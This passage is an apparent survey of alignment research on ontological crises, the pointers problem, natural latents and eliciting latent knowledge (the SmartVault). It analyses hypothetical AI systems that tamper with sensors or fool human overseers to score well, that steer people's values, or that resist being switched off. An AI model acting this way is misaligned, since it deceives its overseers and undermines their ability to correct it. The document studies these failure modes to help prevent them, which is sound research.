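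The best solution is also not a very close match. In the new model, an agent that moves left from the middle reaches square 2. Predicting the same move through the old model gives a probability of about 0.51 for the left end and only 0.35 for square 2.

The choice of penalty also affects the map. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value depends on which distribution is treated as the true one. Another called the search for a specific algorithm highly premature because it involves so many hard philosophical problems.

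The corridor shows the effect of this choice. The simplest reverse map would send the old squares 2 and 3 straight to the new squares 2 and 4. But predictions made through the old model would then give zero probability to a step right from the new square 2 ending in the middle square, where it actually ends. Giving zero probability to something that happens carries an infinite penalty, so the method has to assign the middle square some weight. The best solution gives it 0.270 from the old square 2 and 0.283 from the old square 3. A measure without infinite penalties could favour a different map, and therefore different utilities.

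The worst case for De Blanc's map is two states that behave identically, because the map must depend only on how states behave, not on their labels. Suppose the old model contains a sealed box with either a diamond or a piece of glass inside, and no action or observation can ever distinguish the two. Swapping the two states in the map leaves the total penalty unchanged, so the diamond's utility of 1 could be assigned to the glass instead.

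De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change or the new model uses time steps of a different length. A designer could rule out some bad translations by hand for a model of a five-square corridor, but not for a model of the physical world.

### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, avoids translation by defining the reward so that it applies to every model from the start. The agent doesn't have to see the reward as it earns it. For example, someone in Dominica who pays for malaria prevention in Africa may never see the result. However, some hidden rewards are impossible to pursue.

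Suppose an agent has two actions and always receives the same observation. In one possible world, the first action leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth 0. In the other, these values are swapped. An agent that starts out considering both worlds equally likely can never learn which one it is in, so it expects 0.5 per step forever. If the initial state is worth 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, its expected total is 5. An agent that knew which world it was in would get 9.5. As with the sealed box, the two states have different values but no observable difference.

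Kosoy's remedy is to attach rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies the probability of every observation after every sequence of actions the agent might take. If two states in a model lead to the same predictions, they correspond to the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. A model with atoms and a model with quantum fields both predict observations, so each of their states corresponds to an instrumental state, and a reward function over instrumental states applies to both models.

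Kosoy adds a condition for mixtures. If a coin toss decides whether the agent is in state $\theta$ or $\theta'$, the reward has to be the corresponding average:

$$R(p\,\theta + (1-p)\,\theta') = p\,R(\theta) + (1-p)\,R(\theta')$$

Otherwise the reward would again depend on something that no observation could reveal.

The first theorem is that the continuous reward functions which meet this condition are exactly those the agent can estimate by experiment. For each one, the agent can follow a procedure that is certain to end, and score the result so that the average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. The score from a single run may be far off, and the experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a box with a shuttered window. Opening the shutter shows the agent what it has made but also sets off machinery that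 ruins the paperclips. The agent should open the shutter occasionally while it learns, and otherwise leave it closed.

The second theorem says that an agent can learn to do well with such a reward. Kosoy's algorithm picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts on it for a while, runs the experiment, and starts again. Its average shortfall per step, compared with an agent that knew the world from the beginning, is at most proportional to

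$$\left((1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/3}$$

as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. The shortfall therefore goes to zero, but slowly. Looking 10,000 steps ahead instead of 100 reduces this expression by a factor of only about 3.7.

The theorem assumes a finite world with no irreversible mistakes, in which the agent can see the state but doesn't know how the state affects the reward. For instance, a robot sorting balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver, but has to find out which metal is heavier.

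### What imperceptible rewards leave open

This definition makes the reward independent of any one model, but it ties the reward to observations. Suppose a picture of a diamond covers the camera lens, and no action will ever remove it or reveal that it is there. If a room with a real diamond would lead to the same predictions, the two situations are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The definition rules out only tricks that a later experiment could expose.

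Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the agent's history, so a record of placing the picture could lower the agent's reward. But an agent that loses this record may never be able to estimate its reward again. These reward functions are also so flexible that any behaviour is optimal under at least one of them.

The agent's own death causes a similar difficulty. A robot bodyguard might have to block a bullet to save someone. If the robot receives no observations after its destruction, all the futures in which it is destroyed are the same instrumental state, whether the person lives or dies. The reward therefore can't depend on whether the sacrifice was worthwhile. Kosoy suggests that an external adviser who knows the value of these futures might help, but leaves the proof to later work.

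A designer who starts with a goal in one model still has to extend it to all instrumental states, and there may be many ways to do so. Suppose an agent can test a stone by heating it or by scratching it. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that it passes each test. In the old model, a diamond passes both and is worth 1, while glass fails both and is worth 0. The reward functions that fit these values and satisfy the mixture condition have the form

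$$R(x,y) = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,y$$

The new model contains a third kind of stone, which passes the heat test and fails the scratch test. Its reward is $\alpha$, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Kosoy proposes choosing the reward function that varies least, or the one with the shortest description, but expects the first rule to leave some functions tied. She also sees no reason why de Blanc's map should produce a function of the required kind.

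### People who learned physics

People have been through several revolutions in physics without losing interest in food or their families. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* remarked that learning apples are made of atoms had not made them harder to eat. If people can change their ontology so easily, a capable agent might manage it too.

The essay's explanation is that people never replace their everyday model. It describes a robot that collects loose change around a house, using a model of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function is defined over coins and the new model contains only particles. People keep their everyday model and values unchanged, and add a few rules about when to consult physics. For example, a physicist can calculate how a fire will heat a room without deciding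 which movements of particles count as comfort.

An agent could copy this arrangement by predicting with the new model and evaluating with the old one. But it would need a way to translate the new model's predictions into the old model's terms, which was the purpose of de Blanc's map. People can do this for fires and apples without being able to say how, so their success doesn't give a designer a method or show that their method would work in unfamiliar cases. The essay expresses doubt that everyday categories will work for minds that have many copies or merge into groups. People already disagree about when a foetus can feel pain and how much animals' pain matters.

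LessWrong's *ontological crisis* entry gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example, but the essay describes this as a mild crisis at most. When a world of gods, people and matter becomes a world of people and matter, most of the objects that the person's values refer to are still there. A change to a world of particles would remove all of them.

Another commenter under the essay proposes a way to keep every value. The world determines a person's mental picture of it, and the picture determines the person's judgement. Combining the two steps gives a rule from the world directly to a judgement, whatever the world is made of. But this rule also preserves every mistake in the first step, so it assigns the same value to a real diamond and a fake one that produces the same mental picture.

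Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends the ordinary human response as a principle. If people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles, they could conclude that warmth doesn't exist, or they could value the motion as they had valued warmth. The article recommends the second as the default, but acknowledges that an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent. The default is harder to apply if people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of chilli peppers as one thing, since these have different physical causes. The principle also doesn't include a method for translating what an agent valued into the terms of its new model.

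A change of ontology can also reasonably change what someone values. *Science-informed normativity (2022)* considers an egoist who accepts the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The egoist then no longer has a single "future self" to care about. A reasonable egoist would start to place some value on the experiences of people who are partly the same person, and so move closer to utilitarianism. A utilitarian would have little to revise, because they already care about everyone's pleasure.

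But the same discovery could lead another egoist to care less about their own distant future, or to draw a line at some degree of similarity and ignore everyone below it. All three could claim to have kept their original goal. Each still has something real to care about, since identity survives as a matter of degree. But as a further comment on the LessWrong essay points out, translating a value is much harder when its object turns out not to exist.

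## Ghosts and strangers: Wentworth's pointers problem

De Blanc's agent had to carry a goal from its old model into its new one. An AI that works for a person must similarly carry the person's goals into a model that may describe the world in quite different terms. Wentworth described this version of the problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People want the things they value to be so, not just to seem so. But those things are variables in people's own models, and some may not correspond to anything in the world. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for that person.

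### A person as a Bayesian agent

Wentworth uses an idealised agent as a stand-in for a person. Its world model $M$ is a causal network, a set of variables $X$ with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility under that model:

$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_M\left[u(X) \mid \text{do}(a)\right]$$

The term $\text{do}(a)$ means that the agent itself brings about $a$, rather than learning that it happened. Most of the variables in $X$ are latent, including trees, cars and other people. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

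The utility function takes the variables themselves as inputs, not the agent's estimates of them, so the agent may never learn how much utility it got. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the engraver leaves your name off, you will probably never find out, but you still won't have got what you wanted.

The model can also describe far more than the agent could compute. A short program can define an infinite list and compute each entry only when it is needed, and Wentworth thinks people treat the world in a similar way. If utility is a sum, $u = \sum_i f_i(X_i)$, and a decision affects only $X_3$, the agent only has to compare values of $f_3$. A person can therefore value the happiness of somebody in Mumbai without ever thinking about them.

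### Why the AI can't just ask

An AI might show a person pictures from several possible worlds and ask for a ranking of the worlds. In one world, a mass killing is taking place in a country that gets little attention. None of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as one without the killing. Pictures from a few other worlds include news footage of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person objects only to killings that are reported in the news, and aim for a world where killings go unreported.

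The person's judgement plays the same role as the camera did for the agent guarding the diamond. The AI makes the world look better to the person, and the easiest way to do that is to control what information reaches them.

The repair that worked for the diamond was to judge each plan by the present model. Similarly, the AI could ask the person to rank descriptions of its possible actions instead of descriptions of the worlds they lead to. Wentworth gives three reasons this may fail. The person can't work out all the consequences of an action. The person's model may predict the consequences wrongly. And the action may not fit into the model, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval person's model.

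The AI therefore adopts the person's mistakes if it plans with their model, but if it plans with its own, that model may not contain the variables that the person's utility depends on. Wentworth compares the second case to learning to imitate a text-search program without having any text.

The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in the agent's model, if any do. A solution must also define "correspond" precisely enough to give an AI an objective. Some latent variables, such as those for ghosts and perpetual motion machines, have no counterpart, but others clearly seem to have one. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree helps to predict the next, so Wentworth thinks the pattern behind the word "tree" is not just in people's heads.

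### What choices leave out

Watching what a person does wouldn't fully reveal their values either. Let $X_1$ be something the person's actions affect and $X_2$ the happiness of a stranger whom they don't affect, and suppose that $u = f(X_1) + wX_2$. For any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_M[u \mid \text{do}(a)] - \mathbb{E}_M[u \mid \text{do}(b)] = \mathbb{E}_M[f(X_1) \mid \text{do}(a)] - \mathbb{E}_M[f(X_1) \mid \text{do}(b)]$$

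The weight $w$ has cancelled out. The person acts the same way whether they wish the stranger well ($w = 1$), wish them harm ($w = -1$) or don't care ($w = 0$). This holds even for a perfectly rational agent, so it isn't a result of human bias.

A person's choices also depend only on their estimates. Suppose two people give to a charity that secretly keeps the money. One wants children to be fed, and the other only wants to believe they are. As long as neither suspects the charity, they behave identically.

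Asking what each donor would do if they knew the truth could distinguish the two, but this requires data on choices that neither has faced. Abram Demski, whose earlier essays gave Wentworth the word "pointers", published clarifications in 2021, also titled *The Pointers Problem*. He notes that the theorems for recovering a utility function from choices require far more choices than anyone makes. Leonard Savage's well-known theorem, for example, requires preferences between all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states of the world, and many of these assignments could never arise.

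Real people are also irrational, so an observer has to guess their mistakes along with their values. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that behaviour always fits too many combinations of values and mistakes, and that choosing the simplest one doesn't help. For example, someone who maximises $u$ behaves exactly like someone who minimises $-u$, and the second description is hardly longer than the first.

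### Would people choose the experience machine?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a famous test of the claim that people want things to be so, and not merely to seem so. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked, such as those of writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Once inside, they would believe the experiences were real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and concluded that something matters to them besides how life feels from the inside.

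The machine combines a delusion box with forgetting. An agent would plug in if its goal was defined over its observations or its later beliefs. But if it wanted to write a novel and judged the plan by its present model, it would stay out, because it would foresee that no novel gets written.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had always been in the machine, and to choose whether to leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. That rose to 87% when he said they were prisoners in real life, and to 50% when he said they were rich artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people who refuse Nozick's offer may do so because they prefer the life they know, whether or not it is real.

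Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of participants refused the experience machine in a version of Nozick's original question. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in such a machine, had nearly all of his best experiences there, and now had to choose between the machine and reality. Just over half of the participants thought the stranger should choose the machine.

These surveys show that refusing the machine is weak evidence of a wish for reality, but they don't show that people are indifferent to it. Nearly half of Weijers's participants still chose reality for the stranger, even though it meant less pleasure and there was no familiar life to protect. Wentworth's argument needs only that people sometimes care about more than appearances. The surveys also concern the life of the person in the machine, whereas most of Wentworth's cases are about others. A parent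 might be willing to enter the machine and still pay for their children to be fed outside it, even though once inside they would believe the children were fine either way.

A hedonist, who holds that only experiences make a life go well, can accept that people refuse to plug into the experience machine. In *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), Matthew Silverstein argues that people want contact with reality because that desire has usually led to happiness. Their refusal would then be evidence of what they want, but not of what is good for them. This may save hedonism as a theory of well-being, but it concedes that people want contact with reality, which is what matters for an AI trying to give people what they want.

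The pointers problem would be easier if a person wanted only pleasant experiences for themselves. The AI would still have to find that person's pleasure in its own model, but it wouldn't have to find ghosts or engraved plaques. This advantage disappears if the person cares about everyone's pleasure, because other people's feelings are latent variables too.

### Learning a concept from labelled examples

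In the 2018 essay *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski had already looked at how an AI might learn a goal about the world. The essay's example is a system trained to build bridges. If the system learns to recognise bridges from camera images, it can satisfy the goal by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. It could instead learn a model of the world by prediction alone, then learn from labelled examples which states of the model contain a bridge. It should then reject the video plan, which doesn't involve a physical bridge. If the model changes, the system can relearn the concept from the same examples, which is one possible answer to the diamond maximiser's difficulty.

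The labels are also part of the world. The concept "situations that people labelled as a bridge when training this system" fits the examples at least as well as "a bridge". If people mislabelled 10 scenes out of 1,000, the correct concept would match 990 of the labels and the wrong one would match all 1,000. Adding examples can't fix this, because ruling out the wrong concept would require a scene that people both labelled as a bridge and didn't label as a bridge.

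Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds, including ones where a bridge is built with nobody there to label it. Their answers would count against the idea that a bridge is whatever received a label during training. But another idea, that a bridge is "whatever people call a bridge when they read a description of it", would still fit every answer. The system would also have to describe the states of its own model in terms that people understand.

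### Finding a concept and training on it

One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that it treats two different problems as one. In the first, a person and an alien talk until they agree on exactly what human happiness is, but the alien still doesn't care about it. In the second, a child believes in ghosts, a concept that, unlike happiness, may not refer to anything. The commenter proposed calling the first a motivation problem, and expected an advanced AI to understand English well enough for a sentence to pick out the right concept.

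Wentworth replied that people also need to know which of the AI's variables represents the concept, or have some other way of pointing to it, before they can train the AI on it. Suppose training has made an AI maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the person means and still supply a design with a harmful side effect that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

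The commenter's distinction is still useful because the two problems have different remedies. Language models now carry out everyday requests about dogs, butter and strangers, so for ordinary concepts there is more reason to doubt that training has given an AI the right goal than that it knows what the words mean. A better grasp of language won't solve the problem with ghosts, because even an AI that understands the word perfectly has no ghosts to make happy.

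### An AI with no word for depression

Some concepts fall between happiness and ghosts because they are roughly right. Demski's example is depression, which people tend to talk about as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms. Many psychologists believe that it is a group of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people couldn't grasp this second view, but an AI used it and had no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't simply convince people that they are cured. Using their cruder model would also be a waste, because the AI could treat the separate problems better with its own.

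Wentworth would look for the best translation between the two models. Demski starts from the person's model, which has a variable for depression and can also have one for the AI's estimate of depression. The person can then use everything they believe about the AI to judge how closely its estimate follows actual depression. They may decide that the AI is the better judge, just as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist over themselves.

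The AI's estimate has to track depression itself, as the person understands it, and not the person's opinion about who is depressed. An AI that only had to agree with that opinion could succeed by changing it. However, Demski's proposal depends on what people believe about the AI, and they could be wrong to trust the AI.

### Deciding what to do about the ghosts

The ghost example has an easy answer, because if there are no ghosts, nobody has to make them happy. Demski makes it harder by supposing that a person's whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors, including their reasons for being honest and working hard. When the person learns that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values and give up the ghost explanation. They might drop every value they had explained through ghosts and keep only things like physical pleasure and dancing. Or they might go through their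 values one by one and ask which they would have held anyway.

The person may not trust their first reaction to the news. An AI that predicted that reaction perfectly would still not have identified the response the person would approve of after careful thought.

A commenter under Demski's essay doubts that such cases matter much in practice, because most of a person's values don't depend on the variable they use to explain them. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will probably still protect their family. Another commenter points out that people who burn incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like the smell. Some of these other reasons may be worth respecting even if ghosts don't exist. Both comments make the disaster look less likely, but an AI still has to work out which reasons mattered.

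Demski concludes that the person's own preferences about how to revise a failed concept should settle these questions, rather than any general method for matching models. Wentworth partly agrees. He expects that a general method could find the right counterpart for most concepts and report an error for the rest, and he accepts that there is no obviously correct way to treat the errors. This division is sensible if the method does report an error when it fails. De Blanc's map would not, because it always returns some translation, however poor.

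Leaving the decision to people also gives the AI a reason to influence them, since it could do better by steering them towards values that are easy to satisfy. Demski considers an AI that serves only a person's current values. It has no reason to change those values, but its goal changes whenever they do. An AI that kept the values the person had when they switched it on would be more consistent, and might therefore resist if the person later tried to switch it off.

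### One basic model behind every theory

In a review of Wentworth's essay, Kosoy calls the question important but not very new, given the work of de Blanc and Demski. Kosoy thinks the essay's main omission is that people learn. A person weighs a range of hypotheses against the evidence rather than holding one fixed model of the world, so the task is to define a utility function that applies to all of those hypotheses.

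Kosoy begins with a basic model that contains the things the person cares about and leaves much of their behaviour open. Every detailed hypothesis must come with a map $\iota$ from its own states to the states of the basic model. If $r$ is the reward in the basic model, the reward in a detailed state $s$ is

$$R(s) = r(\iota(s))$$

Suppose a person wants their dog to be content, and their basic model has the dog as either content or unwell. A hypothesis about atoms and one about quantum fields must each specify which of their states include a content dog, so the person can switch between them and keep the same goal. This works only if the basic model fits whatever the world turns out to be like. If every state in the basic model includes ghosts, every hypothesis has to place ghosts somewhere.

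Demski and Kosoy would also give the AI the person's prior, the weights the person initially gives to different hypotheses. The person then has good reason to trust the AI's plans. Kosoy argues that even with the same goal and prior, the AI can do better than the person because it can have different senses and means of acting, including access to a computer, which lets it consider hypotheses that the person could not. Kosoy leaves open what such an agent can guarantee when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ in value.

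### Natural latents

Wentworth's own approach develops the observation about trees. If a variable captures a pattern that any good predictor has to use, an AI should be able to recover it, however the AI's model is structured inside. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when this is guaranteed.

They divide what the agents can observe into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

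- **Mediation.** Once $\Lambda$ is known, neither part gives any more information about the other: $P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$.
- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough to determine $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

An explainer with the same title, *Natural Latents*, describes two drawings. Alice covers a page with random green and purple lines. She copies only the green ones and sends the copy to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. The set of green lines is a natural latent. Each drawing shows all of them, and someone who knows them can learn nothing about the purple lines in one drawing from those in the other. The temperature of a gas is another example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to measure it, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

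The main theorem assumes that two agents, here a person and an AI, give the same probabilities to everything that could happen in $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that the latent variable in each agent's model mediates between the two parts. The person can then be certain that their variable is a function of whichever mediating variable the AI uses if and only if the person's variable is natural.

For the proof, suppose the person's variable is natural, and fix the AI's variable at some value. Then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But these two are always equal, because both are the person's variable. Two independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary, so the AI's variable determines the person's.

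In the other direction, the AI might use a full record of $X_1$ as its latent variable, since this trivially mediates between the two parts. The person's variable must then be computable from $X_1$ alone and, by the same reasoning, from $X_2$ alone. This is the redundancy condition. In the art example, an AI that remembered every line of Alice's drawing could still work out which lines were green.

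The theorem also holds approximately. If a latent misses the mediation condition by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, and either part of the observations leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the person's variable $\Lambda'$, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains for someone who knows $\Lambda$. Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example with a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12. A guess based on the bias would then be wrong no more than 6% of the time.

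### What the theorem does for ghosts and strangers

Suppose the attic and cellar of a house always creak on the same nights. The owner blames a restless ghost, while the AI's model has a variable for wind. If the ghost and the wind predict the same creaks, and nothing else links the two rooms, "the ghost is restless" is a natural latent, and the theorem guarantees that the AI can compute it from the wind. But an AI that shut the windows to calm the ghost would not really be giving the owner what they wanted. The variable the theorem identifies makes the same predictions, but it may not be what the person cared about.

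A stranger's happiness raises a different problem because it may fail the redundancy condition. Someone who hides their misery behind a smile leaves no sign of it in much of what other people can observe. Their happiness might pass if $X_1$ and $X_2$ were the states of the stranger's brain at two times, but most people make no predictions about brain states, so the AI would have no predictions of theirs to agree with.

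The approximate version also bounds only the average error under ordinary conditions. Suppose a translation gets a yes-or-no variable wrong in one situation in 10,000. Averaged over all situations, this leaves negligible uncertainty about the variable, at most about 0.0015 bits. But an AI that maximised the translated variable might seek out those situations, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited the errors in its model of Doom.

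### Work up to 2026

Exact natural latents are rare, and even the approximate definition is stricter than it looks. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over many rolls. But 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin still leave about 6 bits of uncertainty about its bias to three decimal places. Only a coarser variable, such as whether the coin favours heads, comes close to meeting their redundancy condition.

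A weaker definition, called "stochastic", would admit more variables. It requires only that each part of the observations contain all the information about the latent that both parts together do, even if neither part determines it. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a mirror that fogs up at the same temperatures that give a person goose pimples. Either sign provides as much information about the temperature as both together, but neither reveals the exact temperature. The coarser variable, whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog, meets the strict definition.

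According to the post announcing *Natural Latents*, an earlier version of the paper used the weaker definition and got much less satisfying guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell switched to the strict definition once they believed they had proved that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. They published that proof in August 2025, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. A year later they found a new proof. The result shows that the strict definition excludes fewer situations than it seems to, but the translation theorem never depended on it.

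It is harder to say which human concepts are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for reusing a few examples, such as gases, dogs and trees, and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although human values depend on concepts like these. The essay proposes test cases ranging from balls, oranges and a gas, through dogs in general and one particular dog, to monogamy and consciousness. It doesn't yet work through the mathematics for any of them.

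Readers quickly suggested harder cases. One doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because office chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. An agent that never sits might have no use for the concept. Another reader raised honesty as a harder case. An ant trap deceives ants, but few people would call the person who sets it dishonest, perhaps because people don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. This reader worried that a far more capable AI might see people the way people see ants.

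A follow-up, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, adds that latents depend on the environment where an agent learned them. Visitors from another planet might lack even our most natural concepts until they had looked around on Earth. Likewise, if an AI greatly changed the world, a translation learned before the change could become unreliable.

The same point applies to language models, which have learned mostly from human writing. People have written a great deal about ghosts, and much of it is consistent enough to predict. A variable representing ghosts is therefore useful to a model trained on this writing, whether or not ghosts exist.

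## The SmartVault: reading what another system's model says about the diamond

A language model needs a variable for ghosts because people write about them. Similarly, a model that accurately predicts camera footage should have variables for whatever affects the footage, including tampering with the camera. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how people could train such a model to report what those variables contain, a problem it calls ELK.

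### A vault that plans by its predicted footage

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery, so they leave that to an AI. The AI chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the footage so far, $v_1$, and a possible sequence of actions, $a$, and predicts the later footage, $v_2$.
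2. A second model, trained on people's judgements, estimates how good the predicted footage would look to a person.
3. A search tries many action sequences and picks the one with the best estimate.

If $J$ is a person's rating of the footage, the vault carries out

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[J(v_2) \mid v_1, a\right]$$

This is a goal over observations, with a person's judgement as the last step. The winning plan may be too complicated for anyone to follow. It might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

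But the predictor has to get the footage right. Suppose a plan will let a robber fix a picture of the diamond to the lens and leave with the real one. A predictor that modeled the theft but not the picture would predict footage of an empty pedestal. If the predictor correctly predicts footage of a diamond, it presumably has a variable that represents the picture. People who could find that variable could reject the plan. Better still, they could have the search score each plan by where the predictor's model places the diamond, which would turn the observation goal into a present-model goal.

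Wentworth's pointers problem covers anything a person might value, including the happiness of ghosts. Christiano and colleagues consider only plain questions about concrete things, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They count a method as failing only if the model understands the question but gives a clearly wrong answer, even though it has enough information to show that the answer is wrong.

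### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor that uses its internal calculations to answer questions in terms people understand. The training examples come from times when a weak AI runs the vault, so people can see everything that happens and easily recognize any tampering. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow.

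To find out what this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The two nets can have entirely different variables. A real neural network would be messier, but they expect that any real solution would also have to handle this simple case.

One possible reporter is the direct translator. It works out each variable $h$ in the person's net as a function of the predictor's variables $z$:

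$$h = f(z)$$

Another is the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe:

$$P_{\text{person}}(h \mid v_1, a, v_2)$$

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the translation with the diamond's location. The person has a single variable for it, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The direct translator searches these points for the diamond, then looks up which of the person's values covers the point where it found it. Even here the translation takes some work, because a pack moves around and the translator has to find it among the predictor's points too.

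Suppose that, for the plan with the picture, the predictor assigns a total probability of 0.05 to the diamond being in the vault, 0.85 to it being in the robber's pack, and 0.10 to it being abroad. The direct translator reports a 5% chance that the diamond is in the vault.

The human simulator starts from the footage, which shows a diamond. Imagine a person who thought beforehand that the plan had a 90% chance of keeping the diamond safe. This person believes that the camera always shows the diamond when it is there, and that after a theft it would still show one only 1 time in 50. By Bayes' rule, the footage raises the person's confidence to

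$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.02} \approx 0.998$$

The human simulator therefore reports a 99.8% chance that the diamond is in the vault, even though the simulator is attached to a predictor whose variables imply that this is very unlikely.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lens, diamond on the pedestal (in training) | In the vault | In the vault |
| Clear lens, empty pedestal (in training) | Gone | Gone |
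| Clumsy picture over the lens, empty pedestal (in training) | Gone | Gone |
| Picture that no viewer would notice, empty pedestal | Gone | In the vault |

The training examples can't favour the direct translator, because both reporters match every correct label. They may even favour the human simulator, because people write the labels and the simulator reproduces their mistakes, while the translator doesn't. Demski's bridge-building system had the same problem with mislabelled scenes. If training does produce a human simulator, scoring plans by its answers again rewards the vault for fooling people.

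### Two proposals and how they fail

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that training would produce a bad reporter. One such world, however unlikely, defeats the proposal. They set this standard because a method that works only if AI systems don't outsmart people could fail soon after those systems reach human level, leaving little time to find another. A proposal that loses the game might still work on the systems people actually build.

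One proposal is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, sees that nobody has exploited them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

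The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons in a person's terms but more thoroughly than any person would. It checks all hundred weaknesses, finds that the operator used number 9, and matches the operator's label. Later the vault's AI might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. No amount of careful reasoning in a person's terms would uncover this, so the reporter would describe the room as normal.

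With help from AI assistants, the operator could understand and label more complicated attacks. But an assistant that can explain everything the predictor has learned might cost far more to train than the predictor. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the cost of training, because otherwise developers would have a strong reason to skip it.

Another proposal changes how training scores the reporter and leaves the examples alone. The human simulator needs the finished footage, which the predictor works out last. The direct translator can read the diamond's location earlier. Training could therefore charge the reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads, as well as for its own:

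$$\text{loss} = \text{error in the answers} + \lambda\,(C_{\text{variables read}} + C_{\text{reporter}})$$

Suppose the predictor works through a night in 1,000 steps of computation. By step 200 it has computed that a robber tampers with the camera, by step 300 that the robber takes the diamond, and by step 1,000 what the footage shows. The direct translator can answer after 300 steps, while the human simulator needs all 1,000.

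The breaker replies with a reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe it has stayed. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After step 200, it isn't yet clear whether the robber will take the diamond, but it is clear that nobody would notice. The reporter stops there and answers that the diamond is safe. In training, where nothing fools people, the two conditions always agree, so the shortcut causes no mistakes and can only save computation.

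In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote the report, offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 main prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Several submissions contained ideas or counterexamples new to the center, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

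### Would more sensors be enough?

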